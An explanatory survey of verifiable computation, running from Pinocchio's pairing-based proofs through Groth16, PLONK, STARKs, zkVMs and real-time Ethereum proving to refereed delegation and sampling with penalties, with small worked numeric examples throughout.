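The technique is to put the values in exponents. Take multiplication modulo 607 and the base g = 64, whose powers repeat after 101 steps, so that exponents follow the arithmetic of the field with 101 elements. Suppose s = 5. The polynomials v₁ and v₂ then have the value 5, and v₃ has the value −4. The setup publishes g⁵ = 100 for each of the wires c₁ and c₂, and g⁻⁴ = 292 for c₃. The worker raises each published number to the power of its wire's value and multiplies:

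$$100^2\cdot100^3\cdot292^3=g^{\,10+15-12}=g^{13}=26\pmod{607}.$$

The worker has now computed $g^{v(5)}$ and knows neither 5 nor 13. With numbers this small, anybody can find the exponent by trying all 101 possibilities. In a group with about $2^{254}$ elements, no known method on ordinary computers can do this in a reasonable time. The worker gets $g^{w(s)}$ and $g^{y(s)}$ in the same way. It works out h itself, then computes $g^{h(s)}$ from the hidden powers of s that the setup also publishes, $g^{s}$, $g^{s^2}$ and so on.

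The client now has to test whether v(s)w(s) − y(s) = h(s)t(s) without seeing any of the numbers. Adding hidden values is easy, because $g^a\cdot g^b=g^{a+b}$. Multiplying them takes a *pairing*, an operation e with the property

$$e(g^a,g^b)=e(g,g)^{ab}.$$

In the example, the client checks that

$$e(g^{13},g^{44})=e(g^{20},g^{16})\cdot e(g^{252},g),$$

which holds because 13 · 44 and 20 · 16 + 252 are both 572. With the false output, the right side would have the exponent 577.

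Nobody knows an efficient pairing for plain modular multiplication at a secure size, so real systems use points on specially chosen elliptic curves. The result of a pairing belongs to a different group from its inputs, so the client cannot use it in another pairing and is limited to one multiplication of hidden values. The quadratic encoding suits this limit because it reduces any number of gates to an equation with a single product on each side.

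### Keeping the worker to the circuit

Four hidden numbers that satisfy this equation do not prove anything about the circuit, because the worker might have made them some other way. The actual protocol adds terms to rule this out.

The client first computes the contribution of the public wires itself, since it knows the inputs and the claimed output. In the example, only c₅ is internal. The honest worker contributes 12x to w and 12(1 − x) to y, both evaluated at the hidden point, and the client adds the rest.

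Suppose the claimed output is 61. The client's share of y is then 61x instead of 60x. A cheating worker could cancel the difference by submitting 12 − 13x instead of 12 − 12x, which makes the identity hold again. In the simplified protocol, nothing prevents this. But 12 − 13x is not a multiple of 1 − x, the only polynomial that the circuit provides for c₅ as an output. To stop the trick, the setup picks another secret number α and publishes each hidden value along with a copy whose exponent is α times as large. The worker must submit its share with a matching copy, and the client confirms the match with a pairing. As far as anyone knows, a worker who does not know α can produce a matching pair only by combining published pairs. (The real protocol uses separate secrets for v, w and y.)

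A more careful cheating worker uses only the published polynomials but assigns two values to one wire. Since 5 · 93 = 61 modulo 101, the worker can let c₅ be 12 where it leaves the first gate and 93 where it enters the next. Each gate is then correct on its own, and t divides the resulting polynomial. The setup blocks this with a secret β. For each internal wire, it publishes one hidden value that combines the wire's three polynomials, multiplied by β. The worker has to supply the corresponding combination for its whole proof, and it can do so only if it uses the same wire values for v, w and y. A different secret scaling factor for each of the three prevents the worker from subtracting something from one and adding it to another.

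Gennaro and colleagues had enforced this consistency inside the circuit, which more than tripled the degree of the quadratic program. Pinocchio's main theoretical improvement was to replace that step with the β term. For a medium-sized test polynomial, the new protocol cut setup time by 61% and proving time by 64%.

The proof consists of eight hidden values: the worker's three shares, their three α copies, the quotient h and the β combination. The number of values is the same for every circuit, so every proof is 288 bytes long. Checking a proof takes about a dozen pairings of 0.9 milliseconds each, plus some work for each input and output.

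### What soundness rests on

The claim that nobody can make a matching pair except by combining published ones is a knowledge assumption, meaning that one could extract the underlying polynomial from any worker who outputs such a pair. The security proof starts with a worker who gets a false statement accepted and extracts its polynomials. If t does not divide the extracted p even though the equation holds at s, someone could use the worker to compute $e(g,g)^{1/(s+c)}$ for a number c of their choice. If the wire values are inconsistent, they could use the worker to compute a missing entry in a list of hidden powers of s. The proof assumes that both computations are infeasible.

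These are strong assumptions. The knowledge assumption is not falsifiable, and *Pinocchio* acknowledges that cryptographers have disproved some similar assumptions. The assumptions about powers of s are more conventional, but the list of powers they involve grows with the circuit. A large quantum computer could also recover s from the published key.

### The setup and its secrets

The setup produces two public keys. The worker uses the large *evaluation key* to write proofs, and anyone can use the small *verification key* to check them. Whoever runs the setup must then destroy s, α, β and the other random numbers. Cryptographers call this kind of setup a *trusted setup* and these secret numbers "toxic waste".

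In the example, a worker who knows that s = 5 can claim the output 61 and compute every share honestly, which leaves 315 on one side of the equation and 20h on the other. The worker divides 315 by 20 modulo 101, gets 41, and submits g⁴¹ as the hidden quotient. All the checks pass. No polynomial h exists for this false output, but the client sees only the value at s and cannot detect the forgery. Anyone who has the secrets can prove any false statement about the function.

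A client that runs the setup for its own use only has to trust itself to keep the secret numbers from the worker. Anyone else who relies on the same key has to trust whoever ran the setup. The inventors suggest that a mobile phone company could run the setup once so that its customers could check the work of arbitrary servers. Each customer would then have to trust that the company deleted the secret numbers and that nobody copied them first. The trusted base would therefore include a past event that nobody can inspect.

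Pinocchio also has a private mode, in which the client keeps the secrets and uses them to check proofs faster. Only the client can check proofs in this mode, and anyone who obtains its key can potentially forge them.

### Adding zero knowledge

The worker may have private inputs of its own. In his talk *Efficiently Verifying Outsourced Cloud Computation*, Parno (2016) gives the example of an electricity meter that records a signed reading every half hour. The readings reveal when people are at home. With a zero-knowledge proof, the household can tell the electricity company only the amount it owes and show that this amount follows from the signed readings.

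To hide its inputs, the worker adds random multiples of t to v, w and y. Since t is zero at every gate's point, the gates' values do not change, and t still divides v · w − y. In the example, replacing v with v + 2t changes the quotient from 16 to 16 + 2w = 24 + 16x. At x = 5, the left side is 53 · 44 − 252 = 2,080, and the right side is 104 · 20 = 2,080. Because the multiples are random, the hidden values in the proof carry no information about the worker's inputs.

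Hiding the worker's private data added only 213 microseconds to Pinocchio's setup and about 0.1% to the proving time. This small overhead mattered for Pinocchio's later influence, because a proof is useful to a worker with private data even if the client could easily have done the computation. By 2016, researchers had used Pinocchio to make Bitcoin transactions anonymous, with proofs that no transaction creates or destroys money.

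### Seven programs on a laptop

The inventors tested Pinocchio on seven C programs, using one core of a 2.67 GHz laptop. The table gives results for the largest size of each program. "Native" is the time the laptop took to run the program normally.

| Program | Multiplication gates | Setup (s) | Proving (s) | Public check (ms) | Private check (ms) | Native (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed matrix times a vector | 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 58.9 | 10.1 | 12.4 |
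| Product of two matrices | 1,343,100 | 299.3 | 1,127.8 | 882.2 | 15.4 | 15.5 |
| Polynomial in five variables | 571,046 | 127.1 | 711.6 | 12.7 | 11.1 | 12.9 |
| Image matching | 277,745 | 67.0 | 144.4 | 11.4 | 10.1 | 0.4 |
| Shortest paths in a network | 1,400,493 | 317.5 | 850.2 | 48.9 | 10.8 | 0.3 |
| Simulation of a gas | 283,023 | 75.6 | 165.8 | 10.9 | 9.8 | 0.4 |
| SHA-1 hash | 23,785 | 12.0 | 15.7 | 11.1 | 9.9 | under 0.05 |

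For the two matrix programs and the polynomial, checking a proof took less time than running the program. No general-purpose system had achieved this before. These programs consist almost entirely of additions and multiplications, which circuits handle well. The fixed matrix is an extreme case because its million entries are constants. The million multiplications by these constants add nothing to the quadratic program, which has only one gate for each of the 1,000 outputs.

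The other four programs rely on comparisons or operations on single bits. The processor runs them in under half a millisecond, while a check takes about 10 milliseconds however simple the program is. With large enough inputs, checking would have become faster than running the programs, but their circuits are already large, and the laptop could not handle the circuits those inputs would need.

For the three programs that are faster to check than to run, the savings are small. With public checking, only the polynomial is faster to check, by 0.2 milliseconds. At that rate, a client that runs the setup itself needs about 605,000 runs to recover the 127 seconds the setup took. The worker would spend 712 seconds on each proof, or more than 13 years in total on one core.

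The native programs were also slow. Walfish and Blumberg note that the systems reported to beat local execution were compared with very slow baselines. Their own floating-point program multiplied two 128 × 128 matrices in 3.5 milliseconds, or 1.7 nanoseconds per multiplication. The native program in Pinocchio's test used integers instead and took nearly 12 nanoseconds per multiplication on a processor with almost the same clock speed. A client that wants only a matrix product would do better to use Freivalds's check in any case.

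The worker's extra computation is the larger obstacle. Proving the polynomial's value took about 55,000 times as long as computing it. Most of that time went into operations on the elliptic curve, which are about a thousand times slower than ordinary field arithmetic. Finding h took the next largest share. The schoolbook method tried first took 202 seconds to reconstruct a polynomial of degree 1,000 from its values, while a better algorithm took a third of a second. The paper cites an estimate that computing in the cloud is about 60 times cheaper than in a small company's own office, and treats 60 as a rough limit on the extra work worth paying for. Pinocchio far exceeded that limit, so it made sense only where the worker's machines were idle, the client could not do the job at all, or somebody needed the privacy.

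### The rival systems

Pinocchio's main competitors came from Walfish, Blumberg and Srinath Setty's group, which had been making probabilistically checkable proofs practical. The group published two systems in 2012, Pepper and Ginger. *Taking Proof-Based Verified Computation a Few Steps Closer to Practicality* (Setty, Vu and colleagues, 2012) describes Ginger. In both systems, the long proof is a linear function that the worker never writes out in full. The worker commits to the function using homomorphic encryption, and the client then asks for its value at a few points. This needs only standard cryptographic assumptions. But asking reveals the client's questions, so the client has to prepare new ones for each batch of jobs, and it saves work only if it checks many inputs for the same program together. Nobody else can check the proofs, and they are not zero-knowledge.

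*Pinocchio* reports checking times five to seven orders of magnitude shorter than Ginger's on matrix multiplication, and a worker 19 to 60 times faster. The paper measured Pinocchio's times but estimated Ginger's from its published cost model. The checking figure is for a client with a single job, the worst case for Ginger, which was designed for batches. When Walfish and Blumberg's group ran its own versions of both systems on the same hardware and excluded setup time, checking one 128 × 128 product took 10 milliseconds with Pinocchio and 14 with Ginger.

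The difference came from the setup. Compared with a slow local program that took 103 milliseconds, Ginger saved the client time only in batches of at least about 980,000 products, while Pinocchio needed a few thousand. Pinocchio's client could also spread those products over years and check each answer immediately, because the hidden questions in its key can be reused indefinitely. Ginger's parameters also gave a cheating worker a chance of up to one in $2^{20}$ of escaping detection, compared with roughly one in $2^{128}$ for Pinocchio.

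Setty, Braun, Parno and colleagues (2013) introduced Zaatar in *Resolving the conflict between generality and plausibility in verified computation*. Zaatar combined the two approaches by keeping Ginger's commitment but using quadratic arithmetic programs for the encoding. In Pepper and Ginger, the worker's effort grew with the square of the computation's size unless someone tailored the encoding by hand, and Zaatar removed this problem. Its client broke even after a few thousand products, as Pinocchio's did, and its worker and setup were somewhat faster than Pinocchio's. But it still needed batches and didn't offer public checking or zero knowledge.

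Systems based on the layer-by-layer protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum required much less work from the worker. In 2013 Thaler refined that protocol so that, for some very regular computations, proving a result took only 10 to 100 times as long as computing it, with no setup and no cryptography. According to the 2016 version of *Pinocchio*, Thaler's was the only system in the comparison with a practical worker, which shows how much generality slowed the workers in the others.

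### The limits of a fixed circuit

The key encodes the circuit's wiring, so every new or changed function needs a new key and a new trusted setup. Later systems drop this requirement. The evaluation keys for the largest test programs were mostly between 75 and 380 megabytes, but the verification keys were never much larger than one megabyte.

The circuit also has to be finished before the input arrives, so the number of times each loop runs must be set in advance. If that number depends on the input, the programmer has to choose a maximum, and the worker has to process that many iterations every time. A search that usually stops after 10 steps but might take 1,000 needs a circuit for 1,000. Similarly, when a program reads entry i of an array and i depends on the input, the circuit has to include every entry that i might select. Pinocchio's compiler avoided such circuits by accepting only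 array positions and pointers that it could work out in advance. It handled whole numbers but not floating-point ones, which ruled out much scientific software as people normally write it.

The client must also trust the compiler, since the proof covers only the circuit and not the C program. Pinocchio's compiler was a 3,525-line Python program, which the inventors tested by comparing its results with those of an ordinary C compiler on various inputs. They also had to correct the protocol's checking procedure after the conference version appeared, and a later variant of Pinocchio contained a flaw that allowed forgeries.

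## Proofs for arbitrary programs, 2013 to 2026

Pinocchio needed a new key for every program, and it could not handle a program whose memory accesses depended on its input. In *Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments for a von Neumann Architecture*, Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues (2013) removed both restrictions with a circuit that checks a record of a small processor running the program. The program is part of the circuit's input, so one key covers every program within fixed limits on program length, input length and number of steps.

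### A circuit that checks a processor

The processor, vnTinyRAM, exists only on paper and has simple instructions such as add, compare, jump, load and store. The version that Ben-Sasson and colleagues tested has 16 registers of 16 bits each. The worker runs the program and records the processor's state at every step, including the address of the next instruction, in a table called the *execution trace*. The circuit checks that each row follows from the row before, using a copy of the same small subcircuit for each pair of neighbouring rows. It must also check that every load from memory returned the value most recently stored at that address.

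The memory check is harder, because the relevant store may lie thousands of rows back. The worker therefore supplies the record a second time, sorted by address and then by time. Six memory accesses might look like this after sorting:

| Address | Time | Operation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | store | 4 |
| 12 | 5 | load | 4 |
| 20 | 1 | store | 7 |
| 20 | 3 | load | 7 |
| 20 | 4 | store | 9 |
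| 20 | 6 | load | 9 |

Now each load only has to match the row above it. If the worker claims that the load at time 6 returned the old value 7, the circuit rejects the claim because the row directly above holds a 9.

A worker could still cheat by leaving out the store at time 4. To prevent this, the circuit sends the original record through a network of switches, each of which either swaps two rows or leaves them alone. The worker chooses the settings, but the output always contains exactly the original rows in some order, so the circuit doesn't have to sort them itself. The program sits in the same memory as the data, so this check also covers instruction fetches.

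For programs of up to 10,000 instructions running for about a million steps, the circuit has about 1,420 gates per step, and half of them simulate the processor. Ben-Sasson and colleagues ran complete proofs for up to 32,000 steps on a desktop computer. At that size, the setup took 53 minutes and produced a 10-gigabyte key for the worker. Generating one proof took 29 minutes, or about 19 steps per second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds.

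Generality greatly increased the number of gates for programs that already resemble circuits. Multiplying two 10 × 10 matrices took 1,100 gates with Pinocchio's compiler and about 10 million with vnTinyRAM. vnTinyRAM has the advantage when a program reads an array at a position it has just computed. Pinocchio uses about 2m gates to read one of m entries, while vnTinyRAM uses a single step, usually under 1,500 gates, however long the array is.

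### Groth's three-element proof

Ben-Sasson and colleagues used an improved version of Pinocchio's proof system, with its eight hidden values. In 2016 Jens Groth reduced the number to three. Pinocchio spends most of its eight values on showing that the worker stayed within the circuit's polynomials and used the same wire values in all of them. Groth built these checks into the main equation. The setup picks secrets α and β, and the worker submits A = α + v(s) and B = β + w(s) in hidden form. For an honest worker vw = y + ht, so at the secret point s

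$$AB=\alpha\beta+(\beta v+\alpha w+y)+ht.$$

In Pinocchio's example with s = 5, the values were v = 13, w = 44, y = 252 and ht = 320. With α = 2 and β = 3, the left side is 15 · 47 = 705, and the right side is 6 + 379 + 320 = 705. The setup publishes the sum in brackets only as a ready-made mixture, with one hidden value for each wire, so the worker cannot give a wire one value in v and another in w. The third element of the proof is the worker's share of the right side, which consists of the internal wires' part and ht. (The full protocol uses further secrets to keep this share separate from the client's, and random terms for zero knowledge.)

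Groth16 proofs are under 200 bytes and take three pairings to check, but each circuit still needs its own trusted setup.

### PLONK and the universal setup

PLONK, which Ariel Gabizon, Zachary Williamson and Oana Ciobotaru published in 2019, needs one setup for all circuits up to a chosen size. The setup publishes only the hidden powers of a secret, $g^{s}$, $g^{s^2}$ and so on, which do not depend on any circuit. Anyone can use these to commit to a polynomial f by computing $g^{f(s)}$. To show later that f(z) = c, the worker divides f(x) − c by x − z, which leaves no remainder only if the claim is true, and sends a commitment to the quotient. For example, if f(x) = x² + 1, the quotient for the claim f(3) = 10 is (x² − 9)/(x − 3) = x + 3. The client checks the division with pairings.

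The circuit's gates and wiring also become polynomials, and anyone can commit to them without new secrets. To check the wiring, PLONK numbers every gate input and output. Suppose the output numbered 3 feeds the input numbered 5, but a dishonest worker puts 12 at the output and 93 at the input. PLONK compares the pairs (12, 3) and (93, 5) with the pairs formed by swapping the position numbers, (12, 5) and (93, 3). The two lists differ, but they would contain the same pairs if both values were 12.

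To compare two such lists without sorting them, the client picks random numbers b and c, and the worker proves that the product of all the terms (value + b · place + c) is the same for both lists. This again compares two polynomials at a random point. Many later systems use similar tests for memory instead of the network of switches.

Many people can take part in generating the powers, each multiplying in their own secret. The result is safe if at least one of them deletes their secret. A group can do the same for Groth16, but has to repeat part of the work for every circuit.

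### STARKs and the low-degree test

In 2018, Eli Ben-Sasson, Iddo Bentov, Yinon Horesh and Michael Riabzev described STARKs, which have no secret setup. STARKs use hash trees, as Kilian's argument did, and nobody knows how a quantum computer could break a good hash function efficiently.

A STARK turns each column of the execution trace into a polynomial. Suppose the number in a column must double at every step. If f is the column's polynomial and f(x) is the entry in one row, then f(gx) is the entry in the next, where g is a suitable constant. The rule becomes f(gx) − 2f(x) = 0 at every row except the last. As in Pinocchio, this holds exactly when a known polynomial divides the left side. The worker evaluates f and the quotient at a much larger set of points, commits to the two tables of values with hash trees, and opens a few entries that the client picks at random.

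That is not yet sound, because a worker with a false trace can divide entry by entry and get a table that satisfies the equation at every point. But the table's entries will not be the values of any low-degree polynomial, so the client needs a test for low degree that reads only a small part of the table. STARKs use a test called FRI, and an example modulo 17 shows how it works. The worker claims that a table holds the values of a polynomial of degree at most 3 at the eight points 1, 2, 4, 8, 9, 13, 15 and 16. The honest worker's polynomial is f(x) = 1 + 2x + 3x² + 4x³.

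1. **Commit.** The worker sends the root of a hash tree over the eight values.
2. **Fold.** The client sends a random number, say 5. The worker separates the even powers from the odd ones, f(x) = (1 + 3x²) + x(2 + 4x²). It writes y for x² and adds the two brackets, multiplying the second by 5. This gives (1 + 3y) + 5(2 + 4y) = 11 + 6y, with half as many coefficients. The number of points also halves, because x and −x have the same square. The worker commits to the new table of four values, at 1, 4, 13 and 16.
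3. **Repeat until a constant is left.** With the next challenge, 3, the worker gets 11 + 3 · 6 = 29, which is 12 modulo 17. It sends this number.
4. **Spot-check the folding.** The client picks a random point, say 2, and asks for the first table's values at 2 and at −2, which is 15. They are 15 and 11. The even part is then (15 + 11)/2 = 13 and the odd part is (15 − 11)/(2 · 2) = 1, so the second table must contain 13 + 5 · 1 = 18, or 1, at the point 4. The client opens that entry and finds 1. It then opens the entry at −4, which is 4, folds the pair in the same way and gets 12, as claimed.

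If the first table is far from every low-degree polynomial, folding it with random numbers will almost certainly not produce a constant. The worker then has to falsify entries during the folding, and each spot-check has a fair chance of finding them. A worker who changes only a few entries may escape detection but gains nothing, since the table still determines one low-degree polynomial. It is hard to determine how many spot-checks are enough, and mathematicians have disproved some of the conjectures that designers relied on to decide.

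A polynomial with a million coefficients takes 20 rounds of folding, and every opened entry comes with its path through a hash tree. STARK proofs are therefore hundreds of times longer than Groth's:

| | Groth16 | PLONK | STARK with FRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | secret, for each circuit | secret, once for all circuits up to a set size | no secrets |
| Proof size | under 200 bytes | under 1 kilobyte | tens to hundreds of kilobytes |
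| Checking | 3 pairings | 2 pairings and some other curve operations | hundreds or thousands of hashes |
| Assumptions | knowledge-type assumptions about elliptic curves | knowledge-type assumptions about elliptic curves | a secure hash function, treated as a random oracle |
| Quantum computers | could forge proofs | could forge proofs | no efficient attack known |

All three can be checked in milliseconds. STARKs have an advantage for the worker because hashing and arithmetic on small numbers are much faster than operations on elliptic curves. Most systems for general programs use fields of only 31 or 64 bits, according to a16z crypto's *FAQ on Jolt’s initial implementation*.

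### Proofs about proofs

A proof checker is itself a program, so a worker can prove that it ran the checker and that the checker accepted. This technique, called *recursion*, lets a worker prove a long run in parts. For a run of a billion steps, the worker can cut the trace into 1,000 pieces of a million steps and prove each one separately, in parallel if it has several computers. Each proof includes commitments to the machine's state at the start and end of its piece. The worker then combines the proofs in pairs. Each new proof establishes that the two old ones pass the check and that the second piece starts in the state where the first ended. After ten rounds, a single proof covers the whole run.

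Recursion also lets a worker combine the advantages of different proof systems. The worker can prove the run with STARKs, which are fast to produce, and then use Groth16 to prove that the final STARK passes the check. The last circuit is the same for every program, so a single setup is enough. *zk-X509* (2026) uses SP1, a system that supports this last step with either Groth16 or PLONK. The short proof is cheap to check on a blockchain, where every byte costs money. Unlike the STARK, however, it depends on a trusted setup and does not resist quantum computers.

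A security proof for a recursive system recovers the worker's data one layer at a time, and the effort can multiply at each layer. According to Offchain Labs, the research group of the company behind the blockchain Arbitrum, the field relied on recursion of unlimited depth although nobody had formally justified it. The group has since published a method for justifying it in several common systems, including Groth16 and PLONK.

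### Lookup tables

Where Pinocchio split numbers into bits, newer systems split them into bytes and have the worker prove that each piece appears in a table of the 256 possible bytes. One common method for such a *lookup* has the worker report how often it used each entry. If the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the worker looks up 2, 2 and 3, then

$$\frac{1}{X-2}+\frac{1}{X-2}+\frac{1}{X-3}=\frac{2}{X-2}+\frac{1}{X-3},$$

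with the individual lookups on the left and the table entries with their counts on the right. Had the worker looked up 5, the left side would contain 1/(X − 5), which no choice of counts can produce on the right. The client checks the equation at a random X.

*Jolt*, which Arasu Arun, Setty and Thaler published in 2023, replaces most of the processor's logic with table lookups. A table of one instruction's results for every pair of 32-bit inputs would have $2^{64}$ rows, too many to write down, but no one has to, because the tables are so regular that the client can evaluate their polynomials directly. The circuit then needs only about 60 gates per step, although the lookups add work outside it. Jolt's first version proved about 100,000 instructions per second on a MacBook.

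### From Rust to a proof

These pieces came together in the *zkVM*, short for zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves that an ordinary compiled program ran correctly. Early designs used processors of their own. Cairo (2021), for example, calculates directly with elements of a finite field, which makes proofs cheaper, but ordinary compilers do not produce code for it. Most current zkVMs use RISC-V, an open standard for real processors. A programmer writes a program in a language such as Rust, and a standard compiler turns it into RISC-V instructions. The worker then does the following:

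1. It runs the program in an emulator that records the execution trace.
2. It cuts the trace into pieces and encodes each one as polynomials that satisfy fixed equations.
3. It proves each piece, usually on graphics processors (GPUs).
4. It combines the proofs by recursion into one.

The client holds a short fingerprint of the compiled program and checks the final proof against that fingerprint and the output. It does not need the trace or the worker's private data.

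*Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) describes why the equations are hard to get right. RISC-V addition wraps around at $2^{32}$, but the equations use a finite field, where addition wraps around at a prime. In a large enough field, the equations for a + b = c can require that a + b equal c plus either 0 or $2^{32}$, and that c consist of four bytes from the lookup table. Without the lookup, c could be too large for a 32-bit register, and missing checks of this kind have let workers forge proofs. The trusted base therefore includes hundreds of thousands of equations and, as with Pinocchio, the compiler.

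A zkVM also changes which programs are fast. *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (Gassmann, Chaliasos and colleagues, 2025) tested 64 compiler optimizations on the zkVMs SP1 and RISC Zero. Compilers often replace a division with several simpler instructions. In one example, this made the code 3.5 times faster to run on an ordinary processor but 40% slower to prove on RISC Zero, where most instructions take about the same amount of work to prove. Floating-point arithmetic is very slow because these zkVMs have to emulate it with whole numbers. For common heavy tasks, such as hash functions, zkVMs include *precompiles*, hand-written circuits that replace thousands of instructions.

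### How much slower proving is

In early 2025, proving a program took close to a million times as much work as running it, according to Thaler in a16z crypto's *The path to secure and efficient zkVMs*. Thaler excluded precompiles and special hardware because they can make an inefficient proof system look good. By August 2025, the overhead for Jolt was below 100,000 times, according to *Jolt gets a 6× speedup* from a16z crypto, the venture capital firm that develops Jolt.

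In 2026 a new version of Jolt reduced it to roughly 10,000, as a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* reports. This version relies on lattice problems, which include learning with errors, and should resist quantum computers. Its proofs are under 100 kilobytes. On a MacBook, it proves over 2 million RISC-V cycles per second with the main processor alone and over 10 million with the graphics chip as well. A laptop runs about 3 billion such cycles per second, so at the faster speed, a program that runs for one second takes about five minutes to prove. In 2013, at 19 steps per second on a slower machine, the proof would have taken about five years.

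More hardware shortens the wait further. Sun (2026), in *Proving Ethereum in Real Time with OpenVM 2.0*, reports that OpenVM, a zkVM from the company Axiom, proved a standard benchmark at 139 million cycles per second on 16 high-end GPUs. That is about the clock speed of a small embedded processor.

### Why blockchains paid for it

These proofs suit blockchains well because many computers on a blockchain repeat the same work. On Ethereum, a new block of transactions appears every 12 seconds, and each of the network's *validators*, the computers that vote on blocks, executes all its transactions again to check the result. The size of a block is therefore limited by what an ordinary validator can execute in time. With a proof, one worker executes the transactions and proves the result, and every validator checks the proof in milliseconds. The Ethereum Foundation's *zkevm security overview*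 notes that validators could then run on modest hardware. Blockchains also have a clear reason to pay for proofs, because a wrong result can mean stolen money.

In July 2025 the Ethereum Foundation, which funds Ethereum's development, set a target for "real-time" proving. In *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #1*, Gold (2025) asked for proofs of at least 99% of blocks within 10 seconds, on hardware costing at most $100,000 and drawing at most 10 kilowatts, so that people could run it at home. The proofs had to be at most 300 kilobytes and could not rely on a trusted setup.

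Proving became much faster in 2025. In May, Succinct, which makes SP1, used 200 RTX 4090 GPUs to prove 93% of 10,000 blocks in under 12 seconds, according to The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving*. Later that year it reached 99.7% with 16 of the newer RTX 5090s, according to Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs*. In December, Kadianakis (2025) announced in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* that the speed goal had been met, with proving times down from 16 minutes to 16 seconds within the year and costs down by a factor of 45. The foundation then turned to security, aiming for a provable level of 128 bits by the end of 2026, although raising the security level tends to make proofs longer.

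In July 2026 a preview version of OpenVM proved Ethereum blocks in real time using only four RTX 5090 GPUs. Sun (2026), in *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs*, reports an average proving time of 5.0 seconds over 7,200 blocks, a full day's worth, with 99% proved within 9.7 seconds. The proofs had 100 bits of provable security. In October another developer, ZKsync, said it had achieved real-time proving with a single GPU, with 99% of blocks taking less than 10 seconds, according to EconoTimes' *Celestia Posts 3.07 Tb/s Fibre Result as ZKsync Tests Ethereum Proving* (2026).

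Validators do not yet depend on these proofs. In an October 2026 trial on one of Ethereum's test networks, 16 GPUs produced block proofs in six to seven seconds, but validators still executed the blocks themselves (EconoTimes, *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds*, 2026).

### When a proof is cheaper than running the program again

Let c be the cost of running a program, P the cost of producing a proof and v the cost of checking it. If k clients need the result, a proof saves money when

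$$P+kv<kc.$$

This can happen with many clients, but never with one client and equally priced hardware, because producing a proof takes more work than running the program.

Proving a year of Ethereum blocks would cost roughly $6,100, based on published figures. The benchmarking project Ethproofs (2025) puts the rent of one RTX 5090 at between $0.37 and $0.47 an hour. At $0.42, renting four for the 5.0 seconds needed to prove one block costs about $0.0023, and Ethereum produces about 2.6 million blocks a year. Thaler estimated that an Ethereum node does only about $25 worth of computing a year. If checking a proof costs almost nothing, proofs start to save money at about 245 nodes, and Ethereum has thousands.

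The estimate leaves out some costs. A worker that has to be ready for every block pays for its GPUs around the clock, not only for the 5 seconds in 12 when they are busy, which raises the break-even point to about 590 nodes. The Ethereum Foundation's plan also has each validator check about three proofs from different zkVMs, so that a bug in one zkVM is not enough to make the validator accept an invalid block. Needing three proofs would roughly triple the cost. But blocks have grown since Thaler's estimate, so executing them now costs more than $25 a year.

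The saving is small for a network of Ethereum's size, even with thousands of nodes, and room for growth matters more. Ethereum plans to raise the limit on computation per block from 60 million to 200 million units, and eventually much further. If validators execute every block, they will all need faster computers, but if they check proofs instead, only the few workers who produce the proofs will need them.

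## Rival workers, sampling and secure hardware, 2011 to 2026

In 2026, proving that an ordinary program ran correctly still takes roughly 10,000 times as much work as running it. When that is too much, clients can use checks that take less work but rely on assumptions about the workers or their hardware that a cryptographic proof does not need.

### Two workers and a referee

In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum have the client give the same job to two or more workers. If the answers agree, the client accepts. If they don't, a referee has to find the first step at which the two runs differ. The client can be the referee, because this takes very little work.

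A program starts with 1 and doubles it eight times. Worker A returns 256 and worker B returns 260. The client asks both for their number after step 4, and both answer 16, so their results first differ at a later step. After step 6, A has 64 and B has 65. After step 5, both have 32. The client therefore needs to check only step 6. It doubles 32, gets 64, and rejects B's answer.

This search is called *bisection*, because each question halves the stretch of steps in dispute. A run of 2³⁰ steps, just over a billion, takes 30 rounds. The full state of a real program is too large to send each time, so each worker sends the root of a hash tree over its state. With 32-byte hashes, both workers' roots for all 30 rounds total 1,920 bytes. For the last step, the workers open only the registers and memory cells that the disputed instruction uses, and the client executes only that instruction.

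B can also lie during the search, but this doesn't help. Any state that both workers report must be correct, because A is honest. So when the search ends, B has agreed to a correct state before the disputed step and claims a wrong one after it.

*Refereed delegation* works as long as one worker is honest, even if the client doesn't know which one. With five workers, it still works if four collude, while a majority vote fails if three do. If all five are dishonest or share the same fault, they can return the same wrong answer, and no dispute starts. The job also has to be run at least twice.

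Canetti and colleagues built Quin, a prototype that handled ordinary Windows programs, and tested it on commercial clouds. The bisection protocol assumes only that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), adds a one-round protocol that works for shallow, regular circuits and does not need this assumption.

### Challenge periods

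Blockchain developers adopted the idea in *optimistic rollups*, which execute transactions outside the main blockchain. The referee is a program on the main chain. A worker posts the new state of the accounts, along with a deposit. Anyone who has executed the same transactions and got a different result can put up a deposit and challenge the claim. The two then carry out the bisection through transactions on the main chain, and the loser forfeits their deposit. If nobody challenges the claim before a deadline, the main chain accepts it without checking it.

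The major rollups allow roughly seven days for objections, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025). This *challenge period* has to be long because an attacker might keep an honest challenger's moves off the chain until time runs out. The main chain cannot treat a claim as final until the period ends, but it can accept a claim with a cryptographic proof as soon as it has checked the proof.

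One honest checker is enough to stop a false claim, but only if that checker examines it. *Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* (2022) points out that when cheating seems unlikely, the easiest course is to assume that someone else has checked. If everyone does this, a false claim goes unchallenged. Rewards for successful challengers only partly solve the problem, because the better the system deters cheating, the fewer rewards there are to win.

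### Sampling with penalties

A client with a single worker can recheck a random sample of jobs and fine the worker for any false result. Suppose the client rechecks each job with probability p. A worker who cheats on one job gains g if the client misses it and loses L if the client catches it. Cheating loses money on average if

$$pL>(1-p)\,g.$$

If the client rechecks one job in a hundred (p = 0.01) and the worker saves 1 dollar by cheating (g = 1), L must be more than 0.99/0.01 = 99 dollars, so a deposit of 100 dollars is enough. This works only if the worker does not know which jobs the client will recheck and the client can collect the fine.

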